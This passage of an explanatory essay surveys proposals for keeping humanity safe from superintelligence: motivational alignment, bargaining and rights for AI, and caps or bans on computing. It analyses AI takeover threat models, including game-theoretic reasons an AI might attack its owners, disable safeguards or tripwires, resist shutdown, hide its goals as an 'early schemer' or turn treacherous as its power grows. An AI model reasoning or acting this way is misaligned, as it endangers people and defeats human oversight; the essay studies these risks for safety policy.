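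In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (August 2025), Carlsmith explains why that is so difficult. Developers can safely test a system only in situations where it could not cause a catastrophe, but they need it to behave well in situations where it could. If it fails there, they cannot try again. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". It isn't always hard: Carlsmith is confident that a best friend would not commit murder given the chance, though the friend has never had one. Several things make it harder with AI:

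- People may be unable to tell whether an AI's behaviour is good, for instance whether it is being honest.
- They may recognise bad behaviour and still fail to train it away.
- They cannot create every situation in advance, such as a world in which someone really has cured cancer.
- The AI may be trying to mislead them.
- They do not understand how it thinks.

As systems become more capable, there are also fewer situations in which it is safe to test them. A superintelligence skilled enough at manipulation might be dangerous in any long conversation.

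Carlsmith's outline of a solution begins with an AI that reliably follows instructions wherever testing is safe. Developers then have to make sure that it isn't faking obedience, and learn enough about how its behaviour changes between situations to expect it to obey in dangerous ones too. Finally, they give it instructions that rule out a takeover, which Carlsmith considers comparatively easy. Developers could run behavioural experiments far more thorough than any on humans, and use methods for seeing what happens inside the system. Carlsmith does not claim that this is a workable plan.

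The outline doesn't require the AI to love anyone. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. This aim is more modest than Hinton's and probably easier to test, since checking whether an AI followed an instruction is simpler than checking whether it cares. But whether an obedient AI does good depends on the people instructing it. The best argument for attempting Hinton's harder task is that an AI that cared about everybody would refuse to help a tyrant.

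### Machines that seem to have feelings

Boran cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that computers could at best simulate caring because they lack the chemistry and physiology that maternal instincts depend on. People would be just as safe with a simulation if it always acted for their good. Boran doubts that it would still do so once its incentives changed, and training results like those of Kutasov and colleagues cannot yet show whether it would.

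Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, objects even to AI that appears to have feelings. In the essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (August 2025), he warned that developers could soon build systems that convincingly seem conscious, and that many users would believe they are conscious and campaign for their rights. He wants developers to avoid giving that impression. In December 2026 he called protecting AI models' welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*. He argues that models will become very hard to control if they are trained to believe that their welfare matters.

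Hinton told TMTPost that he believes AI is already conscious, which Suleyman denies. But Hinton wants an AI that puts people before itself, so both men regard an AI with strong interests of its own as a danger. An unselfish AI could also be hard to control, because if it believed people depended on it as a baby depends on its mother, it would have a reason to resist shutdown for their sake. People who thought of it as a mother might also be reluctant to shut it down. Suleyman would avoid this by keeping AI a tool, which protects people for as long as they can control it. Hinton proposed a motherly AI because he expects people to lose that control.

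## Coexistence by bargain: making cooperation pay for the AI

Russell and Hinton would both make an AI safe by giving it suitable aims. A bargain is a fallback in case developers fail and build an AI with other aims. People trade with strangers who don't care about them, because both sides expect to gain. Likewise, an AI that expected to gain more from dealing with people than from overpowering them would have a selfish reason to keep the peace.

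### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, have worked out the idea in the most detail. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider an AI of moderate power, which might defeat humanity but could also lose. Its aims partly conflict with those of the company that owns it. Under present law the company may delete or retrain the AI at any time, and has a good reason to, because an AI that shared more of the company's aims would be worth more. Either would stop the AI from pursuing its own aims, so it has a reason to disable the company. It also has a reason to disable police and governments, since they would take the company's side.

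In the model, each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. People attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, and the AI attacks by permanently disempowering people. The payoffs are only illustrative:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by holding back. So whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

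Threatening to punish the AI would not help, since an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. The law could instead forbid people from deleting it. Suppose people still make the AI work for them, but the law guarantees it 1,500 of the 5,000 they would have gained by attacking. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting for 1,000, and people prefer their 3,500 to the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this solution is fragile. If an unopposed attack were worth only 3,999, people would insist on keeping 3,000, and the AI would rather fight for 1,000 than accept the remaining 999. People would also give something up every day they honoured the protection, so the AI would have reason to doubt that they would continue.

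*Against Coercion* (2026) raises a similar worry based on human psychology. It suggests that an AI told to adopt someone else's values or be destroyed would respond mostly with mistrust, as a person would. But an AI might well respond differently, since it has no human temperament. Salib and Goldstein's argument is stronger because it requires only that the AI plan ahead and have something to lose.

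### How trade could change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. A contract not to attack each other would not work, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all future deals. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have seized by attacking.

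Each side then does best to stay peaceful if it expects peace and to attack if it expects an attack, so each has to trust the other. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, 17% is enough. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AI systems are still weak enough for people to exploit, because giving up that advantage would be a believable sign that people meant to cooperate.

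Some evidence suggests that trade encourages peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies are of people, who are much closer to each other in ability than to a superintelligence.

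Salib and Goldstein's figure of 1,667 deals also leaves out discounting, the lower value of gains that come later or may never come. They say that including it would generally only mean that more deals would be needed, which is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal carried a 0.1% risk of being the last, trade would be worth 3,000 on average, however long the two sides hoped to continue. The risk would have to be below 0.06% for trade to be worth more than an attack.

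In the model, victory also yields a one-time payoff, while the gains from trade accumulate. But an AI that had seized the world's factories and computers would go on using them. So when choosing between trading and seizing everything, it would have to compare what each would let it achieve over time.

An AI's dependence on people could change that comparison even without contracts. Suppose people run the power stations and repair the computers, so that an AI that overthrew them would get only 2,500 in the original table. It would then prefer the 3,000 from mutual restraint, provided it trusted people to hold back too. But once robots could do the repairs, the AI would gain more from victory and the dilemma would return, so early dependence only gives people time to establish cooperation.

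Treating humanity as one player also ignores conflicts of interest within it. Salib and Goldstein note that a company keeps the benefit of replacing a disobedient AI, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation. The company might therefore attack when humanity as a whole would prefer peace. Both sides have choices besides attack and restraint. An AI could make itself so useful to hospitals, banks and armies that removing it would be ruinous, and a government could release computing power to it in stages as long as the AI kept to agreed limits.

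### The condition for peace

Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning if it attempts a takeover. If it cares only about the average result, it prefers peace when

*V*(peace) ≥ *p* × *V*(success) + (1 − *p*) × *V*(failure)

Suppose peace is worth 60 to the AI, a successful takeover 100 and a failed one 0. If a takeover attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, its expected value is 100*p*, so peace holds as long as *p* is at most 0.6. At a 90% chance of success, peace would have to be worth at least 90 to the AI, and at 99%, at least 99.

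The formula also shows why an AI that expects deletion is dangerous. For such an AI, peace is worth 0, the same as failure, so any chance of success makes a revolt worthwhile. Giving it property raises the value of peace and gives it something to lose. But the AI may become stronger without changing its aims. An AI that traded honestly for years at *p* = 0.5 would have a reason to revolt at *p* = 0.9 unless people improved their offer. This is the treacherous turn again, though the AI need never have pretended to be more than a self-interested trader.

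The AI will accept a smaller share if fighting would destroy resources. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that destroys 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives them more than that. If the AI were certain to win, it would want 80%, and people could keep at most the 20% that the war would have destroyed. Their share would then depend entirely on how much damage they could do.

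Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest systems that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an AI takeover. Losing those chips would hurt the AI far more than it would hurt people. But such a system would be the first thing a careful AI tried to disable, and a false alarm could destroy the chips needlessly.

A cautious AI would also settle for less. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems to prefer a modest certain gain to a gamble on a huge one. An AI that values a share *x* of all resources at *x*^(1/*k*) would accept a certain share of *p*^*k* instead of a chance *p* of getting everything. A larger *k* means a more cautious AI:

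| Chance that takeover succeeds | Share wanted by a risk-neutral AI (*k* = 1) | Cautious AI (*k* = 2) | Very cautious AI (*k* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 35% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |

Making an AI cautious helps a lot while the outcome of a revolt is uncertain, but hardly at all once the AI is almost sure to win. Caution could even encourage a revolt if the AI thought people might break their promises, because cooperating would then be the riskier choice. Developers would also have to succeed in training the AI to be cautious after failing to give it the aims they wanted.

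Peace with an AI can leave people worse off than they were before it arrived, when they controlled everything. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, therefore compares the peaceful bargain with the world before AI. If new technology makes resources ten times as productive when people use them, people need only a tenth of those resources to be as well off as before. In that case, an AI that neither cares about people nor needs them will leave them better off than before only if they could destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce.

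The same damage becomes a smaller fraction of the AI's output as that output grows. If people could once destroy 20% of it, they could destroy only 0.2% after a hundredfold increase. The share they need would also shrink if their own resources became more productive, so it matters whether the share they can destroy falls faster than the share they need. Mohseni assumes that people's leverage eventually becomes too small, which is plausible for a superintelligence but does not follow from the model.

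### Would people still have something to sell?

One reply is that people could remain useful even to an AI that was better at everything. Suppose a person can make either one design or two repairs in a day. With a day's computing, an AI can make either 1,000 designs or 100 repairs. The AI gives up ten designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. If the AI trades the person five designs for each repair, it ends up with five more designs than if it had made the repair itself, and the person gets ten designs a day instead of one.

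Economists would say the person has a comparative advantage in repairs. Salib and Goldstein argue that this advantage could last a long time, because an AI that gets better at the work it values most gives up more by doing anything else. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many to find, so it might always prefer to hire people to look after its computers.

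However, comparative advantage does not guarantee anyone a living. The person's two repairs save the AI a fiftieth of a day's computing, so it will never pay more for them than that computing costs. If a day's computing costs $5,000, the person could earn up to $100 a day, but that limit drops to $1 if the price falls to $50. Economists whom Mohseni cites reach the same conclusion for a fully automated economy, in which wages fall to the cost of the computing that can replace human work.

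Whether people could live on such a wage depends on what they need to buy. Salib and Goldstein admit that if an AI is short of energy, it does better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They are more hopeful about an AI that is short of chips, since people do not need chips to survive, and suggest that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors to end an energy shortage. But making and running chips takes energy, and land that grows food could hold solar panels instead. Noah Smith thinks well-paid jobs may survive, except in a world where energy can be turned into more computing.

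People could live on income from property instead of wages, as the economist Robin Hanson has suggested. That would work only if AI systems continued to respect the property of people they could overpower. Comparative advantage gives them no reason to, because it shows only that trading is better than having no dealings at all, and an AI could also take what people own. The value of human labour makes peace worth more to the AI, but at $1 a day the difference would be very small.

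### Open options, rival AIs and promises

An AI might also spare people because it could not undo their extinction. Suppose it thought there was a 1% chance that people would one day be worth 1,000 to it, and that keeping them would take resources worth 5. Their expected value would be 10, so it would keep them. This is a fair argument against extermination, but it provides little protection against takeover, because the AI could keep the option open with a few thousand people in a reserve or, using even fewer resources, with frozen embryos.

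Several AI systems might keep one another in check, since any that attacked people would risk being weakened when its rivals struck. But rivals can also agree to divide a weaker party. In the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria were wary of one another's growing power, yet they partitioned Poland among themselves until nothing was left. AI systems might reach such an agreement more easily than empires did because, as Salib and Goldstein point out, many copies of one AI with identical goals could act as a single decision-maker.

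Mohseni finds a further problem if AI systems that keep more resources for themselves spread faster than the others. Systems that care about people then last only if something reliably penalises those that do not. Monitors could impose penalties, developers could retire selfish systems, or customers could leave them. If the monitors are AI systems, the penalties could collapse. Suppose selfishness makes a system grow 5% faster, but caring systems are willing to penalise it. The penalty is 10% when all the other systems care, and it falls in proportion as fewer do. Selfish systems lose ground as long as more than half of the others care. Below half, they gain ground, the penalty shrinks further and caring systems disappear.

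Promises are also hard to rely on when one side is growing stronger. The AI may sincerely offer people a generous share today, but nothing will hold it to the offer once it can take everything. People who foresee this have a reason to attack while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein argue that profitable trade avoids this problem because both sides want it to continue. But the AI will want it to continue only as long as it expects to gain more from trade than from victory, which becomes less certain as its power grows.

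Verification can help with promises about the present. Salib and Goldstein would require AI systems with property to keep logs of their computing and share copies of themselves with regulators. They would forbid these systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight, and deny them rights to privacy and to make copies. *How to Count AIs* (2026) recommends that AI agents hold their resources through legal entities, so that courts could see the assets and confiscate them if necessary. These measures would make it harder for an AI to grow powerful in secret. They depend on courts and police strong enough to act against the AI, so they are most useful before it could defeat them.

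### Do unequal partners stay partners?

Many species that do not care about each other form partnerships that benefit both, which biologists call mutualisms. Salib and Goldstein mention small cleaner fish, which swim safely into the mouths of predators to eat debris from their teeth. The predator is stronger and could swallow the cleaner, but it cannot clean its own teeth, so it would then have to find another cleaner.

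Cooperation between species often depends on the ability to withhold something. Bacteria in soybean roots supply the plant with nitrogen in return for food. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues prevented some of the bacteria from making usable nitrogen. The plants cut the oxygen supply to those bacteria, which then left roughly half as many offspring. A soybean that gets plenty of nitrogen from fertiliser forms fewer of the root nodules that house the bacteria, because it needs them less. People would be in the bacteria's position if an AI found another source of everything people supplied.

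Some very unequal partnerships have lasted, but the weaker partner usually lost its independence. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside the cells of plants and animals, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, which gave the host control over the mitochondria. They have survived for well over a billion years but cannot live outside the cell. Domestication is another unequal partnership that benefits both sides.

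Mohseni concludes that mutual benefit cannot replace alignment. Once people have no leverage, they can stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them. How much it must care depends on its other goals. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up very little by leaving the planet to people. In that case, a slight concern for them might be enough. But if the AI's goals are insatiable and it values each extra unit of resources more and more as it grows more capable, then in Mohseni's model it must be almost perfectly aligned for people to stay as well off.

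### Deals with today's models

Researchers have begun to test whether offers change how AI models behave. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks, in some cases with up to $4,000 for causes of its choice, to see whether this would stop it from lying to them. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000 on its behalf. But offering money made no more difference than letting Claude take its objections to Fish. The experiment shows that an offer can change a model's behaviour, but it is weak evidence that payment would restrain an AI that could take far more by force.

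Redwood Research's 2025 proposal *Making deals with early schemers* has the more limited aim of bargaining with early AIs that hide their real goals from their developers. It imagines a misaligned model in 2028 that never attempts a takeover, so its developers learn nothing about its goals. They then deploy a more capable successor, which does take over. A deal might have persuaded the earlier model to reveal its misalignment or do useful safety work. Such a deal fits the condition for peace well, because an AI with little chance of winning should accept a modest offer.

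The AI might want to confess but be unable to prove it was telling the truth, as a commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* points out. Paying for confessions could also reward misbehaviour. A model offered $5,000 for evidence of its past scheming might decide to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. In the comments on *Risk-averse AIs*, the reply to this objection is that developers would pay first, giving the AI $1,000 to spend as it liked and seeing what it bought. If the AI believed the money was real, its purchases would reveal what it wanted, such as paperclips.

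That belief may be hard to create, because developers often test models in invented situations. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* warns that it is hard for an AI to trust promises from people who control what it experiences. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (May 2026) sets out rules meant to let models rely on a company's honest offers. According to Transformer, three researchers including Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research want companies to attach a reliable "honest" tag to real offers and to compensate models they have deceived in safety tests. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon, so that the AI doesn't have to rely on promises about the distant future.

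Even an honest deal may be a poor one for the AI. Salib told Transformer that a model that reveals bad aims invites its developers to change it or keep it out of use, so it gains little from the cooperation that follows. It is also unclear who the deal would be with. A promise made in one conversation may not bind other copies of the same model, or the next version, which may have different aims and a better chance of winning.

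## Permanent protection by prohibition: not building superintelligence

A bargain with a superintelligence lasts only while the AI gains from it. Advocates of prohibition would rather not build the AI at all. If nobody builds a superintelligence, nobody has to contain it, tame it or bargain with it, and regulators only have to restrain companies and governments, which are no smarter than the regulators. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Two proposals from that year describe in detail how a ban might work.

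### Aguirre's caps on computing power

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limiting how much arithmetic an AI system may use, counted in operations such as multiplying two numbers. Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. He would control hardware rather than software because anyone can copy a program, but advanced AI chips are scarce. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the chips, and TSMC makes most of the chips themselves.

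Under Aguirre's March 2025 proposal, developers would first have to report the computing used to train and run any model above 10^25 total operations or 10^18 operations per second. They would start with good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually attach a cryptographic certificate to each output. Governments would then set hard caps of 10^27 total operations behind any output and 10^20 operations per second for running a model. No model had reached the first cap at the time of the proposal. Aguirre roughly estimates that the second cap equals the speed of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would reach the first cap in just under four months.

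Much of the checking would be built into the chips. Each holds a secret key for signing messages. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that returns a signed reply within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of whoever sent the question. Manufacturers could also build chips that connect only to others on an approved list, which limits cluster size, or that stop working unless the owner keeps renewing a licence for a certain number of operations. A regulator could then shut down a violator's chips by withholding the next licence, much as Apple can lock a stolen phone.

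Aguirre expects caps this high to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but not every dangerous system near the human level, so for those he relies on liability. A developer would have to pay for any harm done by a system that was highly autonomous, general and intelligent, even if the developer had not been careless. Injured people could claim damages from any company in the supply chain, executives could in some cases face criminal charges, and a judge could order a halt. Regulators would later add licensing, and the most capable systems could get a licence only with quantitative safety guarantees.

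Developers could escape the strictest liability by showing that a system lacked one of the three properties. Aguirre calls such systems Tool AI. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. The boundary would be hard to police because, as Aguirre admits, it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily turn into an autonomous agent.

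### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI, would set the limit on training a thousand times lower, at 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which is over the limit. People could keep using it, but nobody could train another model on that scale.

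The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked down existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to it. At the speed Aguirre assumes for these chips, 16 of them would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

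Governments would also ban research that advances general AI or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblower programmes. Inspectors would look for unfamiliar methods in approved training runs, which would suggest that someone had done banned research.

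Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and then whatever other means coalition members had to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. That wording is broad enough to cover sabotage and perhaps military force. Existing models would stay legal, as would new ones for specific uses such as driving.

Scher and colleagues do not intend the ban to be permanent. Governments might lift it, potentially after decades, once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over many years and agreed on methods that would work for a superintelligence. Aguirre would also let humanity decide later whether to build more powerful systems. Both proposals therefore give humanity time to find another kind of permanent protection.

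### Why advocates think only a ban will work

The draft treaty takes its premise from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They argue that a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction:

1. Developers grow an AI rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model scores well, and nobody can read the model's aims from those numbers or write aims into them.
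2. Training a model to succeed at long, difficult tasks makes it pursue goals persistently.
3. Its goals will differ from the ones its developers wanted. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that contain almost none.
4. Instrumental convergence would give a superintelligence a reason to take the matter and energy that people need, and to stop them from building a rival.
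5. It would win the resulting conflict, possibly by methods nobody had foreseen.
6. Developers can practise only on weaker systems, and they would not survive their first failure with a superintelligence to learn from it.

If this is right, a careful company offers no protection against a careless one, and a ban has to cover the whole world.

The argument depends most on its third step, which requires the AI's goals to be wrong enough to be fatal. One reason to doubt this step is that AI developers can look inside a model and choose its training examples, neither of which was possible in natural selection. Anthropic has also had some success in training models to behave well. But the sixth step remains a serious problem even for someone who doubts the third. The argument shows that catastrophe is a real possibility, but not that it is nearly certain.

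Scher and colleagues say that justifying a ban doesn't require near certainty of extinction, because nobody would accept even a 10% chance of it from any other industry. This is a good reason to act, but not necessarily to choose a ban, which at 10% has to be weighed against less burdensome ways of reducing the risk. They doubt one popular alternative, having AI systems do the alignment research, because systems weak enough to trust may be unable to solve the problem, while stronger ones may already be dangerous.

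### How quickly a cap weakens

A fixed cap on operations limits what an AI can do only if developers continue to need as many operations to reach a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 operations would permit, after about six years, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today. Aguirre cites a slightly slower rate of improvement for image recognition, 2.5-fold a year, and accepts that if it held for the most capable systems, a fixed cap would soon stop being useful.

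Running an AI is getting cheaper even faster. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, September 2026), a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for 0.04 cents a question (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*).

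Suppose that a dangerous system costs $100 million a year to run, so that regulators have only a few dozen possible owners to watch. If the cost fell at Epoch AI's rate, and the computing needed to train a model fell at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, both limits would erode as follows:

| Years from now | Operations to train a model that takes 10^24 today | Yearly cost of running the dangerous system |
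|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | $7.7 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | $590,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | $46,000 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | $270 |

After three years a small business could afford to run the system, and after five almost anyone could. By then, training the model would also take so little computing power that the draft treaty would not require any monitoring.

Epoch AI's figure tracks the lowest cost of running a model that reaches a set score on one of five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games of skill. It does not count operations or measure whether a model is dangerous, and it leaves out the cost of training, which the draft treaty caps. Cheaper hardware probably explains only a small part of the fall, since Roodman and Bye find that the price of computing has fallen only a sixth as fast. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress*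 (2025) cites one of about threefold a year on a single mathematics test and others of up to a thousandfold. According to *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, Epoch AI warns that developers may have trained some models for the benchmarks and that three years of data cannot settle every trend.

The computing needed would also fall more slowly under an effective ban, because the models that need less of it are mostly new ones that somebody had to train. How much more slowly would depend on the research restrictions. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold on its own, and another such idea could arrive with little warning. Regulators could lower the cap every year, but after a little over four years at the threefold rate they would have to forbid runs of 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s can complete in about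 a week. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try, so they want to restrict research as well as chips.

Capable AI on home computers would make a prohibition harder to enforce. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced AI by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Trade data also suggest that smugglers evaded controls to take $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). That would buy about 6,000 sets of 16 H100s at the 2025 price.

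The draft treaty may also already need revision because it assumes that governments act before anyone has an AI that can do much of the work of AI research. After that, Scher and colleagues say, governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which would be more intrusive. By November 2026, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

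Even without erosion, a ban with a 2% yearly risk of collapse would have only a 13% chance of lasting a century. It would have a 67% chance of lasting 20 years, which might give people time to find a better safeguard.

### The record of weapons treaties

Advocates often point to arms control. The earlier draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any and to let international inspectors check their nuclear sites. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors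 did not discover Iraq's secret programme until after the Gulf War of 1991.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, went on using chemical weapons.

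These treaties suggest that bans work better when inspectors have something physical to count. A cap on chips would give them that, as the nuclear and chemical treaties do, but a ban on research would be more like the biological weapons treaty. The Soviet bioweapons programme stayed hidden for years with about as many people as Scher and colleagues think work at the frontier of AI, so secret AI research could be hard to detect even though there are few experts.

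The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays roughly constant, while the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability falls every year. For decades nuclear inspectors have treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. If bomb-making had improved as fast as AI training, 100 grams would be enough after five years. The nuclear treaty survived when four more states acquired the bomb, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a ban on superintelligence could not survive a single violation.

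Self-interest could support a ban on superintelligence more than it supports limits on nuclear weapons. A state controls its own nuclear weapons, so it can want them while fearing everyone else's. But a government convinced that nobody could control a superintelligence would have a selfish reason not to build one, even if its rivals cheated. Aguirre observes that armies have not bred genetically engineered soldiers because they chose not to, and that the world has a poor record of stopping great powers from developing a technology they strongly want. Persuading the US and Chinese governments that superintelligence can't be controlled may therefore matter more than inspecting them.

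### Pacing instead of stopping

Many people who work in AI want to slow its development without stopping it. In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary, in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" with 1,134 signatories (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The letter falls far short of calling for a ban. Dean Ball, who signed it, said that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

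Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous models from the weak ones they had. He calls today's models a "gold mine" for such research and believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. MIRI draws the opposite conclusion from the same progress, because as researchers become able to learn more about danger from a model, developers also get closer to a system they cannot safely study.

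Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next, and that the government could block training or releases. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days for models that advance the frontier. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and security against theft, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

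A waiting period between generations of AI slows progress but does not limit how capable AI eventually becomes. If each generation takes six months to develop, a 90-day wait would stretch ten generations from five years to about seven and a half. The extra time would help if alignment research needs two and a half more years, but not if it needs thirty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) nevertheless calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects it to bring great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

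On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in one respect by proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. If they could not do so, the limits would amount to a ban. How strong the limits were would depend on what counted as proof and who judged it.

Some critics think pacing doesn't go far enough. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Others object to who is proposing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself, least of all on the advice of the company that is winning. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that a slowdown was "literally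 impossible" because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk has since backed the direction of Amodei's September essay, though endorsing the proposal is much easier than complying with it.

### Regulatory capture and lost cures

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to shut out competitors. Audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large company can afford but a small company that customises models often cannot. This objection is strong against any law that imposes the same duties on everyone, though legislators could exempt small developers. Safety advocates reply that small models people can download and alter are dangerous too.

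Sacks's objection applies less well to a cap on computing. Aguirre's caps would bind the largest companies first and let their rivals catch up. MIRI's cap would burden small organisations more, because many universities and start-ups own more than 16 advanced chips. Sacks would rather rely on product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Aguirre also wants liability, but only alongside caps and licences, because no court could award damages after human extinction.

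A more serious objection to a ban is that people would give up the benefits of superintelligence. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Aguirre accepts that some cures would come later under a ban and calls this "a real cost", but expects Tool AI to provide most of what people want.

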